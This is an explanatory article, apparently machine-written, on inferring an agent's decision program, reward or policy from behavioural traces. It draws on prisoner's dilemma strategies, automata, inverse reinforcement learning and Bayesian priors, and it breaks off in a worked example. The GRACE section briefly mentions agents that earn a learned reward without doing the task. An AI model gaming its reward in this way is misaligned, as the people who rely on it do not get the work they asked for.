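# Recovering an agent's decision program from its observed behaviour

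## Background: policies, traces and programs

Recovering an agent's decision program means working out, from a record of what the agent did, the procedure it used to choose its actions, and writing that procedure as code that runs. The agent may be a person, an animal, game-playing software or a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it). An observer can see each move and its circumstances, but not the rule that connects them. For example, everyone at a poker table can see a player's bets, but not how the player decides on them.

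*RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recover an agent's decision program from its observed behaviour. The paper compares this task to that of biologists who had to infer the causes of an animal's behaviour without being able to look inside it. An advantage over biology is that the hidden mechanism is a program in a file, so the researchers can check a guess against it.

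The agent with the hidden procedure is the *target*. The *learner* is whoever tries to recover that procedure, whether a person, an algorithm or a language model. The program the learner finally submits is the *reconstruction*.

### States, actions and memory

The prisoner's dilemma is enough to define the remaining terms. In this game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, two cooperators scored 3 points each, two defectors scored 1 point each, and a lone defector scored 5 while the other player scored 0. If the game is played once, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In the repeated version, the same two players play multiple rounds and know what happened in every earlier round, so each can base its moves on the other's earlier moves.

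An *action* is a single move, here C or D. A *state* is the situation in which the agent has to act, as far as the agent can observe it. An *opponent* is another player whose moves help to bring those situations about. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action: the random player that Axelrod used as a baseline cooperated with probability one half, come what may. A *trace* is the record of states and actions in order,

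s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …

and if the policy π involves no chance, then aₜ = π(sₜ) at every step. The learner has the pairs and wants π.

A policy is difficult to recover from behaviour because it is defined for every state. Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, defines a strategy for a repeated game as a plan that covers every possible history. Any one match follows a single history, so its record does not show what the plan prescribes for the others.

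A policy may also need memory. Suppose the observed state consists only of the previous round, but a player holds a grudge over a defection twenty rounds back. Then the same visible state can lead to cooperation early in the match and defection later, and no function from visible states to actions will fit the trace. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by describing an agent with four components: a set of internal states, an initial state, a policy that maps the current internal state to an action, and a rule that computes the next internal state from the last internal state, the last action and the new observation. In this literature, "state" can therefore mean the state of the game, which is at least partly visible to the learner, or the internal state of the agent, which the learner has to infer.

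### Policies as programs

In principle a policy could be a table with one row per history, but in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that table grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A player that never randomises needs a move for every sequence of moves the other player might have made, which comes to 2ⁿ − 1 rows for a match of n rounds. A ten-round match needs 1,023 rows. The shortest matches in Axelrod's second tournament lasted 63 rounds and would need more than nine quintillion.

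A program doesn't need the table because it computes each move when the move is due. Axelrod's entrants submitted programs, and the 63 from the second tournament survive in Fortran. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got them running on modern machines in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*. On every turn, each program received six numbers: the opponent's previous move, the turn number, the two players' scores, a random number between 0 and 1, and its own previous move. It returned 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. The winner was Anatol Rapoport's tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its code has one working line, which returns the opponent's previous move. The function needs no separate code for the first move, because the surrounding software supplied "cooperate" as the opponent's previous move before round one.

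Whether tit for tat needs memory depends on what the player observes. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) treats it as a program that needs none, while Rubinstein's version has two internal states, and both are right. If the player's observation includes the opponent's last move, as it did in the Fortran version, the player has nothing to store. If the player sees each move only as it happens, it has to remember that move until the next round.

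Other entries were more complex. Champion, named after its author, cooperated for ten moves, played tit for tat for the next fifteen, and then cooperated unless three conditions all held: the opponent had just defected, the opponent had cooperated in fewer than 60% of rounds so far, and a random draw was higher than that cooperation rate. A strategy that uses phases, running totals and chance is easier to write as code than as a table. Knight and colleagues also found a bug in Champion's surviving code, which never initializes one of its variables, so a value left over from one match could carry into the next. Even a perfect record of a single match would therefore lack a value on which Champion's moves depended. It is unclear whether the bug affected the results Axelrod reported.

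### Coding agents

Before language models, researchers who wanted to infer a program from behaviour had to design a small family of programs by hand and search within it. For example, *Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (2016) represents players as small state machines and fits the machines' tables with a genetic algorithm, which searches by combining and mutating candidates. Language models made it practical to use general-purpose code instead, because they can propose a few plausible programs from an enormous space, and a computer can then run each one and discard those that don't match the observed behaviour.

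In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for programs that reproduce the wrong answers people give to abstract grid puzzles, starting from programs that solve the puzzles correctly. Trying every possible change to a single line, more than 16 million in all, reproduced 25.8% of the wrong answers. A language model that saw the wrong answer and proposed edits to several lines at once reproduced about twice as many. Part of that advantage comes from editing more lines, but exhaustive search can't cover multi-line edits because the number of candidates multiplies with each further edit.

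A coding agent runs such a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside OpenAI's Codex. The software sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, and the model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. The software carries out the request, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model returns a final message. Often the main product is the set of files changed along the way. The loop can be simple. The core of *mini-swe-agent*, which Rahmani and colleagues used for most of their tests, is about a hundred lines of Python, and its only tool is the bash command line.

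This suits a learner well, because a guess about the target can be a file. The agent writes a candidate policy, runs it on the recorded situations, lists those where the policy's move differs from the target's, and edits the file. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which the agent keeps its guesses about an unfamiliar environment as Python code that it can inspect, execute and test. Coding agents can also be targets, since their runs leave traces. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) find a cycle of searching, editing and executing in these traces.

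### Three players and their automata

Three players of the repeated prisoner's dilemma will serve as the standing example. "Always cooperate" never defects. "Tit for tat" is Rapoport's entry. "Grim" cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for ever. All three are standard entries in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*. As pseudocode, with each player seeing the other's move at the end of the round:

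```
ALWAYS COOPERATE
  every round:
      play C

TIT FOR TAT
  last = C
  every round:
      play last
      last = the other player's move

GRIM
  provoked = no
  every round:
      if provoked: play D
      otherwise:   play C
      if the other player's move was D: provoked = yes
```

Each of these is also a *finite automaton*, a machine with a finite number of internal states that acts and changes state according to its input. Rubinstein uses the Moore machine, in which the action depends only on the current internal state. It has four parts: a finite set of internal states Q, an initial state q⁰, an output function λ that assigns a move to each internal state, and a transition function μ that takes the current internal state and the other player's move and gives the next internal state. The machine starts in q⁰ and plays λ(q⁰). Once the other player has moved, μ gives the new internal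 state, and the next round begins.

| Player | Internal state | Move (λ) | Next state after C (μ) | Next state after D (μ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | q₁ (start) | C | q₁ | q₁ |
| Tit for tat | q₁ (start) | C | q₁ | q₂ |
| | q₂ | D | q₁ | q₂ |
| Grim | q₁ (start) | C | q₁ | q₂ |
| | q₂ | D | q₂ | q₂ |

Tit for tat and grim differ only in the cell for when the other player cooperates while the machine is in q₂. Tit for tat goes back to cooperating, and grim stays in q₂. In the pseudocode, tit for tat overwrites its variable every round, whereas grim never resets its variable.

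Automata are easy to draw and compare, and Jha and colleagues point out that video games still use them to control large numbers of characters, which might, for example, patrol a border and chase any intruder they find. But automata need more states when a policy has to count. By Rubinstein's count, a player that punishes a defection for exactly three rounds and then forgives needs four internal states. Champion's test of the opponent's overall cooperation rate requires a running total, which a program can store in a variable. In a game without a fixed end, no finite set of internal states can represent every possible total.

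### One trace, three programs

Now let each of the three meet an opponent that cooperates in every round.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | C | C | C | C | … |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C | … |
| Tit for tat | C | C | C | C | C | … |
| Grim | C | C | C | C | C | … |

The traces stay identical however long the match lasts. The longest matches in Axelrod's second tournament went to 308 rounds, but 308 rounds of mutual cooperation distinguish these three players no better than one round does. Against a cooperator, every machine stays in q₁ and uses a single transition, "after C, remain in q₁", which all three share. Rubinstein notes that when two grim players meet, neither ever enters the defecting state, and each could delete it without changing its payoff. Without that state, the grim machine is the same as "always cooperate".

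Five policies fit the same trace even if we consider only machines with two internal states and a fixed start. There are 64 ways to fill in the table for such a machine, and 24 of them cooperate for ever with a cooperator. Of those 24, 20 never defect against anyone, so they all describe the same policy, "always cooperate". The other four are distinct policies. Two are tit for tat and grim. The third answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again whatever the other player did. The fourth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as Pavlov, cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. The number of policies that fit grows once the learner allows larger machines or arbitrary code.

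Different programs can also produce the same moves when the opponent always defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the example of a player that would relent only if such an opponent cooperated at the fifteenth move, which plays exactly like one that would never relent.

Two programs are *behaviourally equivalent* over a set of situations if they act alike in all of them. Always cooperate, tit for tat and grim are equivalent over all histories in which the other player has never defected, but can act differently once it has. The Fortran tit for tat and the pseudocode above are different programs that make the same move after every history, so a learner could not determine from any match which one the target runs. Larger targets bring both kinds of ambiguity. The policies in RevengeBench run to roughly 500 lines of code, and Rahmani and colleagues accept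 that a limited number of games may leave several different programs as candidates. LeGris and colleagues found a median of two distinct programs for each wrong answer they could reproduce.

A learner that has the trace of mutual cooperation must therefore work out whether it can recover the target's code, its policy, or only the goal that the policy serves. It must also decide how to choose among programs that fit the trace equally well, and whether it can arrange a more informative match. If its reconstruction agrees with the target in most situations but differs in a few, the learner has to judge how good the reconstruction is and what it can be used for. For example, a learner that mistakes grim for "always cooperate" will predict it perfectly as long as nobody defects, but will be badly wrong about the consequences of a single defection.

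## What is recovered: a reward, a policy or a program

A learner can try to recover an agent's reward, policy or program from the same trace of its behaviour. The reward is a number for each outcome that measures how much the agent wants it. The policy is the mapping from situations to moves. The program is a procedure that generates those moves, with its steps, memory and special cases. A trace narrows down the policy much more than it does the reward or the program.

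### Three inverse problems

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward and an algorithm searches for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner sees the behaviour and infers the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes. Such a process has states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. An optimal agent maximises the expected value of

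r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner assumes that the agent is optimal and looks for rewards that would make its behaviour so. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a driver these might be speed and distance from other cars, and the learner then only has to find the weights.

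Behavioural cloning skips the reward. It trains a model, usually a neural network, to produce the expert's action from the state, using each recorded state and action as a labelled example. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* describe its main weakness, which is that training assumes the clone will meet the same kinds of states as the expert did. Each mistake can carry the clone into states the expert never visited, where it makes further mistakes. In a remedy called DAgger, the expert provides the action to take in the states that the clone actually reaches, so the expert must still be available.

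Like cloning, program recovery has the immediate aim of reproducing the agent's moves, but the learner has to write down a procedure that could have produced them. Whether this is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning depends on how broadly one uses the term. A reward together with an algorithm that maximises it is a program. Inverse reinforcement learning fixes the algorithm in advance and infers only the reward, so it amounts to program recovery restricted to programs of one form. But Ng and Russell define it as finding a reward, and a program need not contain one. Tit for tat, for example, copies the other player's last move without comparing outcomes. Other programs do contain a goal. Some of the artificial agents that Jha and colleagues built patrol, while others use A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, to find all the green blocks on a map. A learner that can write any code can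 represent both kinds of program without deciding beforehand which kind the agent uses.

### Why one policy fits many rewards

Several different rewards could explain why a player cooperates in every round against tit for tat. The player may want points for itself, since with Axelrod's payoffs steady cooperation is a best reply as long as a point in the next round is worth at least two-thirds of a point now. It may want the highest combined score, which mutual cooperation also achieves. It may simply like cooperating. Its reward may even be zero everywhere, in which case every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal.

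Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested choosing a reward that makes the observed policy optimal and separates it as far as possible from other policies. This rule excludes the zero reward, but it is a convention and adds no evidence about what the agent wants.

Reward shaping produces less obvious cases. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a to

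R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When we add up the discounted rewards, each Φ term cancels against one from the next step, leaving only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The total reward for every course of action from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the optimal policies stay the same. For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 if the other player has just cooperated and 0 if it has just defected. The new reward adds 9 whenever the other player returns to cooperation and subtracts 10 whenever it stops cooperating. An agent with this reward appears to care a great deal about the other player's goodwill, but its best moves are the same as those of an agent that only counts points.

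*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. The answer depends on how the learner thinks the agent chooses. If the agent takes every optimal action some of the time, then a player that never defects can't have a zero reward, because every action would be optimal and it would sometimes defect. The learner gets more information if the agent is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that it makes mistakes, but makes them less often when they lose more reward. The frequency of each mistake then shows how much reward the agent loses by making it. Even then, the learner can't detect shaping or resolve a further ambiguity that involves chance.

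Observed behaviour in one environment may not determine what an action is worth in another. Imagine an animal that presses a lever which releases an apple or an orange with equal probability. If the press is worth 5 on average, the apple could be worth 10 and the orange 0, or the reverse, or the apple 1,000 and the orange −990. If the lever is then changed so that it always releases an apple, the press is worth 10, 0 or 1,000 under these three candidate rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action has different effects in the new environment, then for any value, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the state that follows the action. This ambiguity is harmless if the goal is only a policy for the original environment, because all the candidates lead to the same behaviour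 there.

All of this requires a correct model of how the agent turns its reward into behaviour, which we don't have for people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods assume the agent makes some form of optimal choice with noise and discounts future reward by the same factor at every step. Psychologists have found that people's discounting fits a hyperbolic curve instead. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of the agent's choices led to large errors in the inferred reward. An obvious remedy is to infer both the agent's reward and how it chooses.

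### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this remedy can't work without further assumptions. They split an agent into a reward R and a planner p, a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner captures all of the agent's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the agent's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume that the learner already knows π in full and ask whether it could then recover p and R.

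Armstrong and Mindermann's first premise is that every reward is compatible with the observed policy π, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and returns π. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because such a planner can return the right behaviour for those too. This could be serious for anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

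Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Their second premise is that some absurd pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Any compatible pair gives π in one short step, by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than π itself. And a few extra symbols are enough to turn π into a pair. The player that always cooperates with tit for tat shows how:

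| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cooperates whatever the reward is | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting |
| Takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for cooperating, 0 for defecting |
| Maximises the long-run total | The player's own points |
| Minimises the long-run total | Minus the player's own points |

The pairs in all five rows produce the same moves. The top three are the absurd pairs, which can be built for any policy. The bottom two illustrate the third premise, that every pair has a mirror image in which the agent wants the opposite and is exactly as bad at getting it as the original agent was good at getting what it wanted. The mirror image adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a reward from its negative.

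The final premise is that any pair people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable pair has to specify how irrational the person is in every situation. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the payments but doesn't mark any part of them as a mistake. Judgements about what counts as a mistake also vary between cultures and people, and within one person over time. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they err, which it can't get from behaviour alone.

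They prove the first three premises, given a programming language in which the basic operations are short, but only conjecture the last, which is the easiest to attack. A reasonable pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour. If people really have wants and a way of pursuing them, the shortest program that produces their behaviour might contain both, and the absurd pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The argument also seems to prove too much, since one could likewise split the history of the universe into an empty starting point and a "law" that lists every event, yet physicists still rely on simplicity. A defender can answer that simplicity helps physicists predict events, which for an agent corresponds to finding π, and that the problem arises only when someone asks which part of the description is the goal.

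The mirror image is harder to rule out, since it doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were the shortest of all, its opposite would be only a few symbols longer. Counting running time as well as length doesn't rule out the absurd pairs either, because a planner that just runs π takes about as long as π. Assuming that people tend to move towards what they want would exclude the mirror image, and that would be enough for some purposes, but it is itself a modest normative assumption. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people already share such assumptions.

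### What a recovered policy leaves out

A learner that only has to predict the agent's moves can ignore this problem, because every compatible pair yields the same policy. The argument starts from a known policy, though, and the learner still has the more ordinary difficulty of finding that policy from a limited number of traces.

A learner that recovers only a policy doesn't find out what the agent wants, so it can't tell what the agent would do if the incentives changed. Suppose two players leave identical traces when playing against tit for tat, but one maximises its own points and the other just likes cooperating. If the payoff for a lone defection then rises from 5 points to 50, the first player will exploit tit for tat and the second will carry on as before. Applying a policy recovered from the old traces to the new game requires assuming that the payoffs make no difference. If the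 payoffs had varied during the recorded matches and the player could see them, they would have been part of the state, and the learner could have recovered the player's response to them.

A policy is also of limited use to someone who wants to do better than the agent, because a perfect copy of a clumsy driver would drive just as clumsily. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer to learn a reward for this reason, or because they want to use it in a new environment.

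### Routines and goals

One reason to recover programs instead of rewards is that much ordinary behaviour is routine. Jha and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian at a crosswalk. An observer can predict what will happen next from a script that everyone knows, without working out where the pedestrian is going or why. Inferring a goal would take more effort and might not improve the prediction. Unlike using a script, it would also require an assumption about how rationally the pedestrian pursues the goal.

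A reward can't express some regularities in an agent's behaviour. Rahmani and colleagues give an example in which a language model, GPT-5, tries to infer the program of a target that plays BattleSnake, a game in which snakes move around a grid and eat food. GPT-5's hypothesis was that the target discards unsafe moves, heads for the nearest food, and prefers vertical moves when two moves bring it equally close. A reward for eating food could explain why the target heads for food. The preference for vertical moves takes one line of code, but that reward couldn't explain it, because both moves are equally good.

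The need for memory is another reason to recover a program, though a less decisive one. A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. If the state is just the previous round, no reward gives an agent a reason to hold a grudge as grim does, so the learner would first have to add the grudge to the state. But researchers have also built rewards with memory, in the form of finite automata, and Jha and colleagues mention attempts to infer these from expert behaviour.

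The argument against recovering a program is that a goal may still predict behaviour in situations where a routine fails. Suppose a commuter turns left at the bridge every morning. A program that lists the turns predicts the commute only until the bridge closes, whereas a learner that knows the destination can also predict the detour. Armstrong and Mindermann, despite their doubts about inferring rewards, describe a reward as usually a much more succinct and robust description of a task than a policy, especially if the task involves planning. As the lever example shows, however, a reward is reliable in a new environment only if it is the right one or agrees with the right one there, and the old data may not be enough to tell whether it does.

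A program can also contain the destination and a route-finding algorithm, so a learner that writes code can still represent goals. But on mornings when the bridge is open, the list of turns and the route-finder produce the same drive, so a trace of those mornings doesn't show which one the commuter uses.

### GRACE: a reward in the form of code

A learner can recover either a reward or a policy, and can represent either one as code or as a neural network. Behavioural cloning usually represents the policy as a neural network, and many recent inverse reinforcement learning methods represent the reward as one. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) recovers the reward as a Python function that takes a state and returns a number.

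The method starts with two sets of recordings, one from an expert and one from an agent that acts at random. A language model reads some of them and writes a first set of reward functions. Each function gets a fitness score, which is high if it assigns large values to the expert's states and small values to the random agent's. The system then picks functions, favouring those with higher fitness, and shows the model their code and states they scored wrongly. The model writes corrected versions, and the system keeps the best for the next generation. For some tasks, the system also trains a new agent on the best reward so far and adds its behaviour to the negative examples, in case the agent has found a way to earn the reward without doing the task.

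Sapora and colleagues tested this on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". Eight expert recordings were enough to produce reward functions that could distinguish expert states from others in new recordings. The researchers also trained agents on the recovered rewards. With a single reward function for multiple tasks, the agents succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, an older method that uses a neural network, reached 31% with 2,000 expert recordings per task. On one task, agents trained on the recovered reward succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 39% for those trained on the true reward, probably because the true reward is given only for success and the recovered one can also give credit for progress.

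The results were weaker on other tasks. In one where agents had to open the door that matched a key's colour, those with the recovered reward succeeded 35% of the time, against 79% with the true reward. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, GAIL with 200 expert recordings did better than GRACE. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model was poor at handling the long lists of numbers that describe the body's position.

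The code shows what goal the learner inferred. One function, for setting a timer on an Android phone, gives 0.2 for opening the right tab, up to 0.7 for typing the first digits correctly, and 100 for entering the complete time, whether or not the timer is running. Readers can judge whether that is what the user wanted. But readable code doesn't remove the ambiguity of rewards. In a task that required opening two doors in a particular order, the model often wrote rewards that ignored the order. Sapora and colleagues say that a recording of the relevant mistake easily fixes such errors, so the learner could express the rule but had lacked evidence for it.

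GRACE also does not recover how the expert made its decisions. The BabyAI expert was a bot, a program that solves the levels by algorithm, and the reward function contains no part of that algorithm. The researchers had to train a separate agent for ten million steps to get moves from the reward. The programs that Rahmani and colleagues ask for return a move directly.

### Behavioural equivalence

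Many programs that return moves can be behaviourally equivalent over the histories in a trace. Programs that randomise are equivalent only if they agree on the probability of each move. A trace can at best identify the class of equivalent programs to which the target belongs. Skalse and colleagues group rewards in the same way, according to the data they would produce.

A larger set of histories can split a class but never merge two. The three players from the prisoner's dilemma show how the classes depend on what the opponent happened to do:

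| Opponent's moves in the record | Classes |
|---|---|
| C, C, C, C, … | {always cooperate, tit for tat, grim} |
| D, D, D, D, … | {always cooperate}, {tit for tat, grim} |
| D, C, then either move | {always cooperate}, {tit for tat}, {grim} |

Tit for tat and grim behave identically against an opponent that always defects, so no number of rounds can tell them apart. Three rounds are enough if the opponent defects and then cooperates, because tit for tat then returns to cooperating while grim keeps defecting. A learner that can choose the opponent can therefore learn more from fewer rounds.

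A learner that could see the target's response to every possible opponent would know the target's policy wherever play can lead, but still not its source code. The target's class would still contain any number of programs with instructions that never run. For example, someone could add a line to "always cooperate" that makes it defect for ever after its own first defection. No opponent can trigger this line, so it would matter only if something outside the program, such as a fault, turned a cooperation into a defection. For finite automata, an algorithm can check whether two machines agree on all histories, but no algorithm can do this for every pair of programs in a general-purpose language. To choose within a class, the learner needs a preference that doesn't come from the trace, such as one for shorter programs.

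Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of two decision procedures that have opposite goals but lead to the same move. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money, and call because she estimates from the cards that her chance of winning is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and call because she estimates from his behaviour that her chance is below one half. Reading Alice's code might reveal which procedure she was using, if the variable names meant what they appeared to mean. A learner that reconstructs her program from this hand has no code to read and makes up the variable names itself. Other hands might distinguish the procedures, because the two rely on different information. Without those hands, the learner could produce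 a program that calls because the cards are good, and it would match Alice's move even if she was trying to lose.

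## Weighing candidate programs against the evidence

When several programs fit a trace, or almost fit it, the learner can give each one a probability instead of choosing one outright. Bayes' rule computes that probability from two quantities. The *likelihood* is the probability that the program would have produced the recorded actions. The *prior* is the probability that the learner gave the program before seeing the trace. Together they give

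p(program | trace) ∝ p(trace | program) × p(program),

where ∝ means that the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two programs predict the same actions throughout the trace, their likelihoods are equal and only the prior can separate them. The rule leaves open which programs to consider and what prior to give them.

### Menus of strategies

Economists faced this problem when they tried to work out which strategies people use in repeated games. Engle-Warnick and Slonim (2006), in *Inferring repeated-game strategies from actions*, had 56 people play a trust game. Players A and B start each round with 40 cents each. If A sends the 40 cents to B, the experimenters double it. B then has $1.20 and can keep it all or return half to A. Some matches lasted exactly five rounds, while others continued after each round with probability 0.8.

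The candidate strategies were Moore machines. With at most two internal states, there are 12 behaviourally distinct machines for player A and 26 for player B, and the longest lists of candidates had over a thousand machines. A machine fitted a match only if it reproduced every move the person made. Engle-Warnick and Slonim looked for a small set of machines that, between them, fitted as many matches as possible. Adding a machine can never reduce the number of matches fitted, so they required each machine to fit a minimum share of matches that no other machine in the set fitted. At a threshold of 5%, for example, a machine would need 50 such matches out of 1,000. They then repeated the check on matches played by different people, and moved to a smaller set if any machine fell below the threshold.

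In the matches without a fixed end, this procedure found strategies that punish the other player for not cooperating. In the five-round matches, it found strategies that behave differently near the end. The threshold works somewhat like a prior against complicated explanations, except that it limits how many strategies the population uses, not how complicated each one is.

Requiring a perfect fit is harsh, because a single slip disqualifies a player who otherwise follows tit for tat. Engle-Warnick and Slonim tried to allow for errors, but when they simulated known strategies, they couldn't recover them from such short matches. Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004) allowed for errors in *The Ghost in the Machine*, using a fully Bayesian method. One of their examples is "85% tit for tat", which makes tit for tat's move with probability 0.85 and the opposite move otherwise. They put priors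 on the number of strategies in the population and on the number of internal states in each. They inferred two types of strategy from people's play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both the number of types and their content came from the data, although they still had to choose the priors.

The approach that became common is strategy frequency estimation, which the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette used in 2011. The researcher writes a menu of strategies and assumes that a share φₖ of the population follows strategy k, with a probability ε of slipping on each move. If strategy k agrees with mₖ of a person's n moves in a game with two actions, the probability of that person's record is

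Σₖ φₖ (1 − ε)^mₖ ε^(n − mₖ).

A computer then finds the shares and the error rate that make the full set of records most probable. The estimated shares can serve as a prior for each individual. If half the population plays tit for tat, a new player has a prior probability of one half of playing it too. The standard method assumes that everyone slips equally often. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) relaxes this assumption.

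To test whether strategies estimated from people's moves are right, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed an experiment in which people revealed their strategies directly. Most chose always defect, tit for tat or grim. Estimates from the moves alone also recovered the strategies fairly well, but only under certain conditions.

Fitting a fixed menu of strategies can't identify one that isn't on the menu. Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou (2018), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games*, give an example from the 2011 study. That study attributed more than 80% of play to tit for tat and always defect, but the economist Yves Breitmoser later argued that semi-grim, a more forgiving version of grim, explained the data better. In one form of semi-grim, a cooperating player switches to defecting with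 probability 0.6 after a defection, and switches back with probability 0.4 after a later cooperation. Semi-grim is no more complex than tit for tat, but it wasn't on the menu, so more data would only have increased confidence in the wrong strategies.

### A prior over every program

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues replaced the list of candidate strategies with a prior over automata of any size. Under this prior, a transition usually leads to an internal state that the automaton already uses often, and only occasionally to a new one. Small automata therefore start out more probable, but a large one can become the most probable if it explains the observed moves much better. In simulations, the method recovered known strategies without being given a list of them. It could often predict a player's next move before it had identified the player's automaton, because many of the automata that were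 still plausible agreed on that move.

A reanalysis of the 2011 data, using the 41 pairs of players whose matches lasted at least ten rounds, found relatively little tit for tat. Many of these pairs cooperated or defected throughout, and tit for tat predicts such a record no better than a simpler rule. Part of the difference from the earlier estimates may come from the choice of matches. But the prior matters too, since a researcher who prefers simple rules will classify a pair of steady cooperators as "always cooperate", even if each would have retaliated if the other had defected.

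The same idea extends from automata to arbitrary programs. In work that began in the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed giving a program of L bits a prior proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves it. This formalises Occam's razor and also limits how often the learner can predict badly. Suppose the target is deterministic and its program has L bits. The learner predicts each action by combining all programs, weighted by their current probabilities. The target's own program starts with a weight of at least 2⁻ᴸ and is never wrong, so the probabilities the learner gives to the actual actions must multiply to at least 2⁻ᴸ. Each time the learner gives the actual next action a probability of one half or less, that product falls by at least half, so this can happen at most L times, however long the trace is.

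The guarantee covers the actions in the trace, not whether the learner finds the right program, so it holds even for a learner that mistakes grim for "always cooperate". Solomonoff's method also can't be carried out in full, because it requires running every program, including those that never finish.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that specialised languages make programs in their own domain concise. For example, a data analysis is likely to be much shorter in Stan, a language for Bayesian statistics, than in Python. In the Fortran of Axelrod's tournament, tit for tat and "always cooperate" each need one working line, so a length prior would hardly favour either. If players had to store the last move themselves, tit for tat would be longer.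 Translating between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed length to any program. A long enough trace can outweigh that difference, but real traces may be too short.

A prior can reasonably depend on more than simplicity. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that it could also take payoffs into account, giving less probability to strategies that do badly. They consider a player who has cooperated in every round so far and might be following either "always cooperate" or "tit for two tats", which retaliates only after two defections in a row. "Always cooperate" is simpler, but people would probably guess "tit for two tats", because a player who never retaliates is easy to exploit. Using payoffs in the prior would bring back an assumption about how rational the target is, which learners who recover programs usually try to avoid.

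### A worked example

Suppose the learner considers only "always cooperate", tit for tat and grim, and gives each a prior of one third. It also allows for slips by assuming that the agent makes the move its program predicts with probability 0.9 and the other move with probability 0.1.

If the target plays C, C, C, C against an opponent that always cooperates, all three programs predict all four moves. Each has a likelihood of 0.9⁴ = 0.6561, so their probabilities remain at one third each. A learner that prefers shorter programs will choose "always cooperate", even if the target is running grim.

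Now suppose the opponent defects once, in round 2, and the target plays C, C, D, C.

| Program | Predicted moves | Likelihood | Probability after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C, C, C, C | 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 | 1/11 |
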